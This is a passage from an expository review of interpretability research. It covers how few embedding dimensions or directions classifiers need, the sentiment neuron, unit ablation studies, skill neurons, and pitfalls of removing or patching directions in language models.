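| Qwen3-Embedding | 4,096 | 99.0 (64 × 2) | 100.1 (8 × 8) | 71.6 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 100.8 (16 × 8) | 100.0 (16 × 8) | 63.8 |
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 97.8 (32 × 2) | 100.0 (8 × 8) | 52.1 |
| E5-large | 1,024 | 76.0 (8 × 4) | 99.4 (8 × 4) | 21.6 |
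| Nomic | 768 | 69.7 (8 × 2) | 96.5 (4 × 4) | 12.0 |

E5-large shows the difference between directions and coordinates most clearly. Eight principal components kept 99.4% of its score, while its first eight coordinates, stored with the same precision, kept only 76.0%. Its full score in the 2025 study was 75.69, so 76.0% corresponds to about 57.5, not far above the 44 expected from guessing. A few directions are enough for these classification tasks in all five models, but the first few coordinates are enough only in the three large ones.

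Comparing the models at equal percentages is somewhat unfair to the smaller ones, because 0.1% of a shorter vector is fewer bits. But the gap remains when the smaller models get more bits. E5-large kept 91.0% with its first 128 coordinates at two bits each, while gte-Qwen2 kept 93.2% with its first eight at one bit each.

The reason may be noise, which lowers a coordinate's accuracy in the previous section's one-direction model. An instruction to classify sentiment specifies which differences between texts matter, so the model can reduce the others. E5-large receives the same "query:" prefix for every classification task, and Tsukagoshi and Sasano suggest that its embeddings therefore keep a broader range of information. Most of that information would act as noise on any one coordinate.

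Model size could also explain the gap, since the three large models in the table take instructions and the two small ones don't. But Tsukagoshi and Sasano say classification declines gradually for instruction-based models as a group, including the one with 560 million parameters, which suggests that instructions matter at least as much as size.

In the first table, even 1,024 principal components scored 1.7 points below the full vector. Tsukagoshi and Sasano suspected that the method distorts structure that classifiers need, but a detail of their procedure is a more likely cause. Principal component analysis only shifts and rotates the vectors before discarding the directions with the least variance, and in the newer results, Kisako and colleagues lost nothing with eight components of the same model.

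The exact percentages are slightly optimistic because Kisako and colleagues chose the best combination of dimensions and bits using the scores they report. They also fitted the components partly on texts used for evaluation, although this made almost no difference in a separate check on one model.

### Models trained for truncation

*Matryoshka representation learning* trains an embedding model so that the first coordinates of its vectors are useful on their own, at several lengths. If all these models were trained this way, their robustness to being cut down would come from that training and would be little evidence about fine-tuning in general.

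According to Kisako and colleagues, Qwen3-Embedding and Nomic had this training, while gte-Qwen2, E5-mistral and E5-large did not, so it cannot explain the main result for gte-Qwen2. The random coordinates are further evidence, because this kind of training favours the front of the vector, and in gte-Qwen2 the front was hardly better than a random selection. Nomic had the training but still lost the most in the table above. SFR-2 is a further fine-tuned version of E5-mistral, so its robustness probably has the same origin as E5-mistral's.

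Kisako and colleagues also cite two studies by Takeshita and colleagues. *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings* (2025) found that deleting up to half of the dimensions at random caused only minor losses in retrieval and classification. Retrieval lost little because this cut is much milder than keeping only eight dimensions. The second study, from 2026, found that truncation training could help after heavy cuts, but that models without it could match or beat models with it after moderate cuts.

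### Intrinsic dimension

Other research measures the number of dimensions without cutting down any vectors. The *intrinsic dimension* of a set of vectors is the number of values needed to specify a position within the set. Points along a bent wire have three coordinates each, but their intrinsic dimension is 1, because the distance along the wire is enough to locate them.

One way to estimate it uses each vector's two nearest neighbours, at distances r₁ and r₂. If the vectors are spread evenly in a small region with d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than x times as far away as the first is

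P(r₂/r₁ > x) = x^(−d)

If the data has one dimension, half of the points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first, but only one in 1,024 do if it has ten. The estimate is the number of dimensions, d, that best fits the observed ratios of these two distances.

Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, used this method and two others that also rely on distances between neighbours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 28 open-weight models and collected the last token's vector at each layer. Their estimates of intrinsic dimension mostly lay between 5 and 37, while the vectors had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. In the output of the feed-forward blocks, intrinsic dimension typically rose in the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell. Accuracy, measured by applying the model's output layer to intermediate vectors, tended to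 rise sharply around or just after the peak. Joshi and colleagues describe this as a correlation and warn that the estimates are noisy.

A low intrinsic dimension doesn't show whether a single coordinate can locate a point. The estimate depends only on distances, so rotating the vectors doesn't change it. For example, points on a straight line have an intrinsic dimension of 1 whichever way the line runs. If it runs along one axis, only that coordinate locates a point, but if it runs diagonally across all the axes, any coordinate does. A circle also has an intrinsic dimension of 1, but no single coordinate locates every point on it.

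Intrinsic dimension doesn't give the number of directions that separate the classes either. In the one-direction model, independent noise in all 768 coordinates makes the intrinsic dimension 768, even though a single direction separates the classes. A low-dimensional set of vectors could also vary only in topic or length and contain no information about the class.

In the embedding experiments, a lower intrinsic dimension did not mean that a task needed fewer dimensions. On the Wikipedia texts, gte-Qwen2's embeddings had an average intrinsic dimension of 22.0 with classification instructions and 10.8 with clustering instructions. Two principal components were almost enough for classification, but cutting the embeddings to two lowered the clustering score from 68.40 to 38.64.

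### A probe that uses 107 of 5,376 coordinates

An experiment on a larger model produced a less extreme number. In *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2*, Aviss (2026) modified the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 so that each layer passes part of its state from one token to the next. The modified model can also make several passes through its layers before it produces a token. Extra passes corrected some answers but made others wrong, so Aviss trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict when one more pass per token would turn a correct answer into a wrong one.

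The probe takes the 5,376 coordinates of layer 15 at the first generated token. Aviss trained it on 198 graduate-level science questions, 48 of which had a point at which the model should stop. Using the probe to choose the number of passes gave 117 correct answers and spoiled none. Aviss then looked for the coordinates behind this result:

1. Rank all 5,376 coordinates by their importance in the probe's weights.
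2. Keep only the top-ranked ones and set the rest to zero, without retraining. The smallest number that reproduced the result exactly was 761.
3. Go through these 761 from the least important upwards, setting each to zero and leaving it there if the result stays the same. This left 107.

The coordinates Aviss calls essential are essential only to this probe. Removing coordinates one at a time in a different order might have left a different set. Aviss zeroed them only in the probe's input, so the experiment doesn't show whether the language model needs them.

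Aviss fitted a linear probe to the 107 coordinates and used *leave-one-out* testing to see whether they predict anything on new questions. This means withholding one of the 48 questions, training on the rest and checking whether the probe classifies the withheld question as one where the model should stop. It did so for 39 of the 48 (81%), compared with 29 for the original type of probe, which used all 5,376 coordinates.

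With only 48 questions, the 95% confidence interval around 81% runs from about 68% to 90%. The baseline for comparison is also above zero, because a probe that often answers "stop" will recognise many such questions by luck. The full probe answered "stop" in 37% of all cases. For the linear probe, the p-value that Aviss reports (0.000042) corresponds to a baseline of about 53%.

The way Aviss chose the coordinates is a more serious problem. The pruning apparently used a probe trained on all the questions, including those withheld later, so the choice of 107 coordinates depended on the withheld answers. With thousands of coordinates to choose from and only 48 questions, this could raise the score considerably. A fair test would repeat the ranking and pruning for each withheld question, with that question left out.

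The result with all 5,376 coordinates avoids this problem, though Aviss chose layer 15 partly because it passed the leave-one-out test. That result is modest evidence that the model's state at the first token contains information about whether more passes will spoil the answer. The sample is too small to establish that the signal occupies 107 coordinates, or that the same ones would work on other questions. In gte-Qwen2, random coordinates did almost as well as any others, so fitting the same linear probe to many random sets of 107 coordinates would help show whether the chosen ones are better than random.

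## Units that predict the class and units the model uses

Aviss's probe needed 107 coordinates, but the language model may not use them. Likewise, any single unit that predicts a class may only correlate with what the model uses to decide. Several studies have tested such units by removing them or changing their values.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known predictive unit comes from a model trained without class labels. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a recurrent network, which reads text in order and updates a single vector at each step. The network had 4,096 units and learned to predict the next byte (roughly, the next letter) in 82 million Amazon product reviews. They then ran it on IMDB film reviews and fitted a classifier to the vector at the end of each review. A threshold on a single unit classified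 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. Radford et al. took this to suggest that the unit holds almost all the sentiment information the model retains.

A test that keeps only some units gives no information about the units left out, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested those units too. They used the published weights of the same network and fitted new classifiers to all of its units, to all except the sentiment neuron, and to the sentiment neuron alone. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

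| Dataset | All units | Sentiment neuron deleted | Sentiment neuron only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST (film review sentences) | 91.76 | 91.87 | 88.52 |
| MR (short film reviews) | 87.52 | 86.96 | 84.52 |
| CR (customer reviews) | 91.38 | 90.72 | 88.33 |
| IMDB (full film reviews) | 92.28 | 91.77 | 91.46 |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.7 points, and on every dataset a classifier using the other 4,095 units was more accurate than one using the neuron alone. Donnelly and Roegiest add that the neuron seems to hinder the classifier on SST, where deleting it raised accuracy by 0.11 points. But the scores are consistent with SST's standard test set of 1,821 sentences, on which that gain would be two more sentences classified correctly.

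They also drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and fitted a classifier to each. Most of these classifiers beat the one that used only the sentiment neuron, although only about 24 of the sets would be expected to include that neuron. Each set had 100 units to the neuron's one, so the sentiment neuron may still be one of the best single predictors in the network. But the signal is clearly redundant, as it was in fine-tuned BERT on IMDB.

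Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the neuron only from the classifier's inputs, after the network had processed the text. The neuron was still active inside the network and could influence the other units at every step. Their result therefore shows that a newly fitted classifier can do without the neuron, but not that the network can.

Radford and colleagues also tested the network itself by holding the neuron at 1 or −1 while the network generated reviews. One value produced mostly positive reviews and the other mostly negative ones. They published sample reviews but no measured rate, and some of the negative reviews contain positive sentences. Still, the samples suggest that the network's next-byte predictions depend on this unit. Whether a unit is "used" depends on which output one measures, and the answer differs between the two outputs here.

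The unit may also represent something other than the class it predicts. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence, the accuracy of the classifier using all units fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Averaging the network's vectors over the whole sentence, instead of using only the last one, gave 89.13% on the same altered sentences. The final vector apparently reflects the sentiment of the most recent words, which usually matches the sentiment of the whole review but can differ.

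### Class selectivity in image networks

If a network relies on its most predictive units, removing them should harm its performance more than removing others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues tested this in image classifiers in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). They used a small network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST), an 11-layer convolutional network trained on ten kinds of object (CIFAR-10), and a 50-layer one trained on ImageNet. In the convolutional networks, they counted each feature map as one unit. A feature map is a grid of numbers recording where in the image a learned pattern appears.

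They measured how strongly a unit favours one class with a *selectivity index*:

selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. A unit that averages 6 for dogs and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of (6 − 2)/(6 + 2) = 0.5. The index is 0 if the unit responds equally to all classes and 1 if it responds to only one. It can miss units that carry a little information about many classes, so Morcos and colleagues repeated their tests with mutual information, a more general measure of how much information a unit carries about the class, and got similar results.

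They first set more and more units to zero, in random order, and plotted accuracy against the number removed. Networks trained on shuffled labels, which they could only memorise, lost accuracy sooner than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correct CIFAR-10 labels, the five that did best on new images kept their accuracy through more removals than the five that did worst. Networks that generalise well therefore seem to depend less on any particular few units.

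Morcos and colleagues then removed units one at a time and compared each unit's selectivity with the resulting change in test loss. In the CIFAR-10 networks the rank correlation was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less. In the MNIST network it was 0.095, and many highly selective units had almost no effect when removed.

Most of the negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, which are the relevant ones for a classifier's final representation, a unit's selectivity did not help to predict how much damage its removal would do. Pooling all the layers also pushes the correlation downwards, because selectivity rises with depth while removals do more damage in early layers. This would happen even if selectivity made no difference within any one layer.

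### Redundancy and single removals

Removing units one at a time can miss an important unit if other units carry the same signal. In the earlier example of three identical coordinates, this method would give all three an importance of zero.

Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, raised this objection and removed units cumulatively, in order of how informative they were. They trained small fully connected networks on three image datasets, with 35 to 50 random initialisations for each setting. When they ranked units across a whole MNIST network, removing the least informative ones did more harm than removing units at random, which agrees with Morcos and colleagues. But when they ranked and removed units within one layer at a time, the informative units mattered more. This reversal held for networks with the common ReLU activation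 function, which sets negative values to zero.

This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. It happened because later layers had more informative units than earlier ones. Amjad and colleagues conclude that such measures should not be compared across layers. They also report that removing units together often did more damage than the total from removing each one alone.

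Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes, so *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) measures the loss of accuracy for each class separately. According to Amjad and colleagues, removing the ten units most informative about a class from one layer of an image network lowered the detection rate for that class by more than 40% on average. Removing units can also improve accuracy on other classes, as *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) found in a large image network. In a two-class task, a removal that only made the model more likely to label doubtful texts "positive" would raise accuracy on positive texts and lower it on negative ones, and the average might barely change.

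### Training a network without selective units

Even a joint removal has a limitation. It disturbs a network that developed with all its units in place, so it cannot show whether the network had to develop selective units at all. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, avoided this problem by changing the training. They added a term to the loss:

loss = usual classification loss − α × mean selectivity

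Training discourages selective units when α is negative and encourages them when α is positive. The mean covers all the convolutional layers but not the output layer, which must be selective to classify.

They trained an 18-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The ordinary network (α = 0) had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57%. At α = −1, selectivity fell to 0.22 and accuracy rose to 53.60%. At α = −3, selectivity was 0.12, about a third of its normal level, and accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary network. In a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, they cut selectivity by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by roughly two points. Encouraging selectivity did much more harm, reducing accuracy on Tiny ImageNet to about 25% at α = 5.

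The penalty could have merely rotated the network's representation, leaving combinations of units selective even though single units were not. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the most selective directions. As the penalty grew, these directions became less selective in most layers but stayed about equally selective in the last two convolutional layers.

That exception matters when a model classifies from its final representation, because a linear head can use any direction. In the layers nearest the output, training could apparently make individual units less selective while keeping the directions selective.

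The experiment shows that these image networks don't need highly selective units to classify well. It can't show that an ordinary network doesn't use its selective units, because training with the penalty produces a different network, which may solve the task differently. Leavitt and Morcos also limit their claim to convolutional networks that classify images. To run a comparable test on BERT, researchers could fine-tune it with a penalty on how well any one coordinate separates the classes, then check whether it still classifies accurately.

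### Encoded and used information in language models

Language researchers usually look for important coordinates by fitting a probe to the model's vectors. They rank the coordinates by the probe's weights or performance, then judge the ranking by how well the same probe classifies using only the top few. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that this score mixes the quality of the ranking with the quality of the probe, and that it measures only whether the coordinates contain the information, not whether the model uses it.

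To separate ranking from probe, they combined each ranking with probes other than its own. They studied word vectors from multilingual versions of BERT and RoBERTa, without fine-tuning, and predicted grammatical attributes such as tense, number and gender. Their "neurons" are the 768 coordinates of these vectors, as in most of the experiments described so far. They compared three rankings:

- *Linear* sorts the coordinates by the size of their weights in a linear classifier.
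- *Gaussian* greedily adds the coordinate that most improves a classifier based on normal distributions.
- *Probeless* fits no classifier and sorts the coordinates by the difference between their class averages.

Across 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer, each ranking generally placed informative coordinates above uninformative ones. But in many cases the Gaussian probe did better with randomly ordered coordinates, or even with the worst ones first, than the linear probe did with the coordinates it ranked highest. A high score can therefore come from a strong probe with a poor ranking. Part of the Gaussian probe's success on real attributes came from memorisation, since it also learned the labels well when Antverg and Belinkov assigned them to words at random.

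They then changed the coordinates inside the model and let the remaining layers finish the computation. In most cases they could set about 400 of the 768 coordinates to zero in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without changing the error rate. When errors did appear, the model mostly predicted common words or punctuation, and rarely the same word with a different tense or gender.

A second intervention, which they call translation, moves each chosen coordinate from the average of one class towards the average of another:

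new value = old value + α × (average for target class − average for current class)

The factor α is largest for the top-ranked coordinate, where its reported value is 8, and falls towards 0 further down the ranking. The method succeeds when the model predicts the same word with a different value of the attribute, such as "made" where the text has "makes". Translating 50 coordinates from layer 2, chosen by the Probeless ranking, changed the gender of 37% of Spanish words in this way. Zeroing the same coordinates changed the gender of none, and the total error rate was only 1%.

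The next table gives the success rate for layer 12 of multilingual BERT once changing more coordinates stopped helping, with the number of coordinates changed in brackets.

| Attribute | Linear | Gaussian | Probeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

The Gaussian method, which usually gave the most accurate probe, did worst here. Probeless was usually behind in the probing tests, but here it did best on two of the three attributes and always needed the fewest coordinates. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes overlaps with the information it uses, but the two are not the same.

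The general conclusion is sound, but the comparison favours Probeless. Probeless picks the coordinates whose class averages differ most, and translation moves each coordinate in proportion to that difference. For a given number of coordinates, Probeless therefore picks the ones that translation moves furthest, and some of its advantage could come from the size of the change rather than the coordinates' normal role. A factor of 8 also pushes the top coordinates far beyond the target class's average. A changed prediction then shows that later layers can respond to these coordinates, but not that those layers rely on them for ordinary text. A fairer comparison would give every ranking the same total change and keep the new values within their normal range.

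### Skill neurons

The best evidence that models can use the units that predict the class comes from *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2022). Wang and colleagues used RoBERTa-base with *prompt tuning*, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains only a few artificial token vectors placed in front of the text. The model classifies the text by filling in a masked word that stands for the class.

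Their neurons lie inside the feed-forward blocks, directly after the activation function, and are not coordinates of the final representation. RoBERTa-base has 3,072 of these neurons per layer and 36,864 in total. Elhage and colleagues count them as privileged because of the architecture, so there is more reason to expect single units to be meaningful here than in the final vector.

For a two-class task, Wang and colleagues scored each neuron as follows:

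1. Calculate its average activation at a prompt token over the training texts.
2. Assign a new text to one class if the activation is above that average and to the other if it is below.
3. Measure accuracy on validation texts, letting either class be the one above the average.
4. Take the best prompt token, and average the result over five separately trained prompts.

On SST-2, the best neuron scored 91.6% and the prompt-tuned model 91.8%. On IMDB, the neuron scored 92.0% and the model 91.6%. For tasks with more than two classes, Wang and colleagues split the task into two-class parts and fitted a classifier to the best neuron for each part. This method scored 99.8% on DBpedia, where the model scored 99.7%, but only 56.0% on a dataset of tweets, where the model scored 70.0%. Their statement that skill neurons perform comparably to prompt tuning on every task overstates the tweets result.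 The two-class scores are slightly inflated because they chose the best neuron on the same validation texts they used to score it, though luck cannot account for accuracies above 90%.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the skill neurons. They added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the neurons' activations while the model ran, starting with the most predictive neurons and gradually including more. As a control, they added the noise to neurons in random order. On all seven tasks, accuracy fell much further when they started with the skill neurons. They didn't refit anything, so the drop reflects how the prompt-tuned model works. Donnelly and Roegiest's deletions can't show this, and neither can any keep-only test with a new classifier.

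Adding noise to neurons in random order is a weak control on its own. Neurons differ in how strongly they affect later layers, and the same noise disturbs a neuron more if it normally varies little. Morcos and colleagues accounted for this difference in variation in their own experiments by scaling the noise to each unit's normal variance. Skill neurons may also be more common in some layers than in others, whereas a random order spreads the noise over all twelve.

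Wang and colleagues partly address this worry with another experiment, in which they disturbed neurons in order of how well they predicted the labels of other tasks. Accuracy on the tweet sentiment task fell more when they disturbed neurons selected for film-review sentiment than when they disturbed neurons selected for a different type of task. The second group is a better comparison than random neurons because its neurons also predict some task's labels well. The difference in accuracy loss suggests that the model depends on what information the neurons carry as well as on how active they are.

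Because the test concerns groups of neurons, it doesn't show that the model needs the one neuron that scores 91.6% on SST-2. It probably doesn't, since many other neurons are also predictive. The neurons' predictive power also depends on the trained prompts. Earlier methods, which used activations on the words of the text, found hardly any highly predictive neurons in this model. *On the Relationship between Skill Neurons and Robustness in Prompt Tuning* (2023) accordingly defines skill neurons relative to a particular set of task prompts. But random prompts still gave results well above guessing, and disturbing the same neurons also hurt models adapted by two other methods that leave the neurons' weights fixed. Wang and colleagues infer that most of these neurons formed in pre-training.

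### What a removal test needs

An experimenter has to state what replaces the removed value, because the results can depend on it. In their CIFAR-10 networks, Morcos and colleagues found that setting units to their average did more damage than setting them to zero. Amjad and colleagues found a few cases where the average did slightly less damage. In a ReLU network, zero is often a normal value for a unit, while the average may not be. For example, a unit that is 0 for nine images in ten and 10 for the tenth has an average of 1, a value it never takes. The coordinates of BERT's final vector have no such default value, so results about the best replacement in image networks may not apply to BERT.

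Units also need to be removed together, not just one at a time, because when several units carry the same signal, only removing them all can show that the model depends on it. If accuracy holds after every unit ranked as predictive is removed, either the model gets its answer from elsewhere or the ranking missed units that help only in combination.

Every removal also needs a control that removes the same number of randomly chosen units from the same layer. In *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models*, Durrani, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) kept 20% of BERT's coordinates in a probe's input and zeroed the rest. For parts of speech, the top-ranked 20% gave 90.2% accuracy and a random 20% gave 28.5%. For a more complex grammatical task, the top-ranked set gave 75.1% and the random one 71.1%. Without the random control, both rankings would look successful, although the second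 beat random selection by only four points.

Comparing the chosen units with random ones is not enough when the chosen units are unusually large. Replacing a coordinate with its average typically shifts the logit by the size of its weight times its standard deviation, whether or not the variation is related to the class. Macocco and colleagues' comparison with random coordinates therefore shows that outliers matter more than ordinary coordinates, but not whether this is because of the information they carry or their size. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removes a sentiment direction from Llama and Qwen models and uses random directions as its control, which may not match the sentiment direction's variance either.

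The better control is to remove other coordinates that have similar variance but don't predict the class. For GPT-2's largest outlier, there may be no such coordinate. An alternative is to run the model twice, replacing the coordinate's value with its value from another text of the same class in the first run, and from a text of any class in the second. Both replacements are realistic in size and break the coordinate's connection with the rest of the text, but only the second removes the class signal. Any further loss of accuracy in the second run would therefore come mostly from losing that signal.

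It also helps to decide in advance which result would count against the hypothesis. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, a second paper by Leavitt and Morcos (2020), gives an example. If a network depends on single units that respond to a feature, removing those units should lower accuracy on inputs that contain the feature, in proportion to how strongly the units respond to it. If the network instead depends on combinations of units, removing a direction that mixes many of them should lower accuracy more than removing any single unit.

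## Removing one direction: what it shows about cause

A feature that a model spreads over many coordinates may survive the removal of any one of them. Removing the feature's direction removes its contribution to all the coordinates at once. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) tested such a direction for sentiment in *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*. A later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), gives the fullest removal results.

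Tigges and colleagues used pre-trained models without fine-tuning them on sentiment labels. They added "Review Sentiment:" after a film review and checked whether the model gave "Positive" or "Negative" the higher probability as the next word. Their results therefore concern a direction that the model learned from general text.

### Finding the direction

To find the direction, they wrote short film reviews from a template. Each review had an adjective and a verb that were either both positive, such as *incredible* and *enjoyed*, or both negative. In each layer, they collected the residual stream's vectors at the adjective and looked for a direction that separates the two kinds of review. They tried five methods:

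- the difference between the average positive vector and the average negative one
- the line between the centres of two clusters, which an automatic grouping method (k-means) finds without labels
- the weights of a linear classifier
- the first principal component
- *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which runs the model during the search

DAS swaps the values along a candidate direction between positive and negative reviews, then adjusts the direction so that these swaps change the model's answer as much as possible. The other four methods use only the vectors, or the vectors and their labels.

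The five methods found similar directions. In GPT-2's first layer, any two of these directions had a cosine similarity between 0.73 and 0.99, compared with at most 0.02 between any of them and a random direction. Each direction's weights were spread over many coordinates, so none was sparse.

### Removing it

Let u be a direction of length 1. The value of a vector h along u is the weighted sum h·u, and removal subtracts that amount of u:

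h′ = h − (h·u)u

For example, if h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), then h·u = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The component of h′ along u is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. Both coordinates have changed, but the component perpendicular to u is the same.

This formula sets the value along u to zero. In the film-review test, Tigges and colleagues set it to its average, m, instead, which gives h′ = h − (h·u − m)u. If m were 1.5 in the example, h′ would be (1.7, 0.6).

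They took one-sentence reviews from SST and kept those that contain a comma and that the language model Pythia-2.8B had classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100%. They then removed the DAS direction in every layer, either at every token or only at the commas. The "logit difference" in the table is how much higher the model scores the right answer than the wrong one.

| What they replaced with its average | Fall in logit difference | Accuracy |
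|---|---|---|
| Random directions at every token | under 1% | over 99% |
| Sentiment direction at every token | 71% | 62% |
| Sentiment direction at commas | 18% | 82% |
| Whole vector at commas | 17% | 81% |

Guessing gives 50%, so the fall to 62% means the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. Tigges and colleagues also removed the direction on 2,000 longer IMDB reviews, half positive and half negative, that the model had classified correctly. Accuracy fell to 57%.

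The test included only reviews the model had classified correctly, so disturbing the model could only lower its accuracy. Removing random directions showed that disturbance alone did almost no harm, but this is a weak control. In a vector with thousands of coordinates, a random direction accounts for a tiny share of the variance, while DAS searches for a direction with a large effect on the answer.

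### Commas and names

The commas matter because the model collects sentiment from earlier words in their vectors. Removing the sentiment direction at the commas alone caused nearly half of the accuracy loss (18 of 38 points). Replacing the whole vector at the commas lowered accuracy by about the same amount, so this direction seems to hold most of the information the model uses from commas for this task.

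Tigges and colleagues call this the "summarization motif" and report it at punctuation, names and certain nouns. In GPT-2, the word *movie* near the end of the template has this role. They traced the template task to nine attention heads. Some of these heads move sentiment from the adjective and verb to *movie*, and others move it from all three words to the end of the prompt.

They compared the two routes in short stories about characters who love or hate parties, where the model has to predict whether one of them feels excited or nervous. They replaced the information that attention heads copy from chosen tokens with information from a story with the opposite preferences, and fixed how much attention each token received so that the model could not shift attention to other tokens. Replacing the information from the phrases before the commas lowered the logit difference by 38%, and replacing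 it from the commas and full stops lowered it by 37%. Replacing both lowered it by 75%, the sum of the two effects.

The punctuation mattered more when more text followed each character's preference. The full stops had 0.29 times the effect of the phrases themselves with no extra text, and 1.15 times with 22 irrelevant tokens. Removing sentiment only from the emotional words would therefore miss a large part of what the model uses.

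### What the fall to 62% leaves open

On these reviews, the model's answer depends strongly on its values along the sentiment direction. The direction came from template sentences but still worked on reviews people wrote, so it isn't just an accident of the data used to find it.

After the removal, 29% of the logit difference remained, and accuracy on IMDB stayed 7 points above guessing. The model may also use other directions, or part of the same feature may remain if the fitted direction is slightly off.

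The direction's effect also varies between datasets. In Pythia-1.4B, swapping the value along this direction between two reviews in a single layer reversed the model's preference for every template pair but only 53.5% of SST pairs. Searching for two or three dimensions instead of one lowered the SST figure to 49.0% and 39.4%, respectively, perhaps because larger subspaces fit peculiarities of the template.

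It is also uncertain whether the direction carries one feature or several correlated ones. The positive and negative words in the template differ in the opinion they express, but also in other ways, such as how pleasant the things they usually describe are. Tigges and colleagues' examples of the direction in ordinary text include medical terms such as *cancer* and *migraine*, and names such as Walt Disney World and Bashar Assad. A sentence about a migraine describes something unpleasant, but it need not express a negative opinion.

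Some evidence suggests that the direction represents more than a list of pleasant and unpleasant words. In 27 examples with negation, such as "Don't doubt it", the negated word's value along the direction nearly always changed sign between GPT-2's first and tenth layers. But negation can reverse pleasantness as well as opinion. A better test would use texts in which the two differ, such as an enthusiastic review of a film about cancer.

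### Changing the answer through an unused pathway

Intervening on a direction can also change a model's answer through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a small network that has one input x, three hidden units and one output:

hidden vector = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

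Unit 1 varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. Unit 2 could affect the output but is always 0. Only unit 3 both varies with the input and affects the output.

Suppose the network runs with x = 1, and an experimenter copies in values from a run with x = 5. This is called *patching*.

| What the experimenter copies | Hidden vector | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Unit 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
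| Units 1 and 2 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Value along the diagonal between units 1 and 2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying the value along the diagonal, (1, 1, 0)/√2, adds 2 to both units. Unit 1, which doesn't affect the output, determines the size of this change, and unit 2, which is normally inactive, passes it to the output. The output becomes 5, which makes the diagonal appear to carry the input, even though copying both units in full has no effect.

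A removal test can go wrong in the same way. Removing the diagonal with the projection formula changes (x, 0, x) to (x/2, −x/2, x), and the output becomes −x + x = 0 for every input. The network then appears to depend completely on the diagonal, even though its normal output comes from unit 3 alone.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2. Given a sentence in which Mary and John went to a store and John gave something to someone, the model should complete it with "Mary". They used DAS to find a direction among the 3,072 hidden units of the feed-forward block in layer 8, then replaced the value along that direction with the value from a sentence with the two names in the opposite order. This weakened the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, whereas replacing the values of all 3,072 units strengthened it by 8%.

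The matrix that turns these hidden units into the block's output discards at least 2,304 of their 3,072 dimensions. Makelov and colleagues therefore split the direction into a part that the matrix discards and a part that it uses. Patching only the part it uses weakened the preference by 13.5%. So most of the original effect depended on variation in the discarded part, as in the small network.

They consider the residual stream less prone to this problem, and accept a DAS direction they found there as genuine. Earlier research had already located the signal for the order of the names at that point in the model. Tigges and colleagues' sentiment direction is also in the residual stream.

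In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The small network gives the first objection some support. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating its hidden layer can give the diagonal the role of unit 3, so calling one route real and the other illusory depends on the choice of axes. They respond that a real transformer leaves much less room for such rotations, because they would have to mix the activations of different components. To show that a route is unused, an experimenter therefore needs to know which components produce the signal and which use it.

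### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare the effect of patching each direction with the effect of patching the whole vector, so they don't have to decide which route is real. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of a vector add up to the effect of patching all of it. In the small network, patching unit 3 changes the output by 4, and so does patching the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2. Patching the other diagonal, (1, −1, 0)/√2, changes it by −4. These three effects add up to 4, which is also the effect of patching the whole vector. One direction can therefore have a larger effect than the whole vector only if the combined effect of the remaining directions has the opposite sign.

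For example, in the template reviews, patching along the DAS sentiment direction changed the answer by 109.8% of the difference between a positive and a negative review. Patching the whole layer changes it by exactly 100%.

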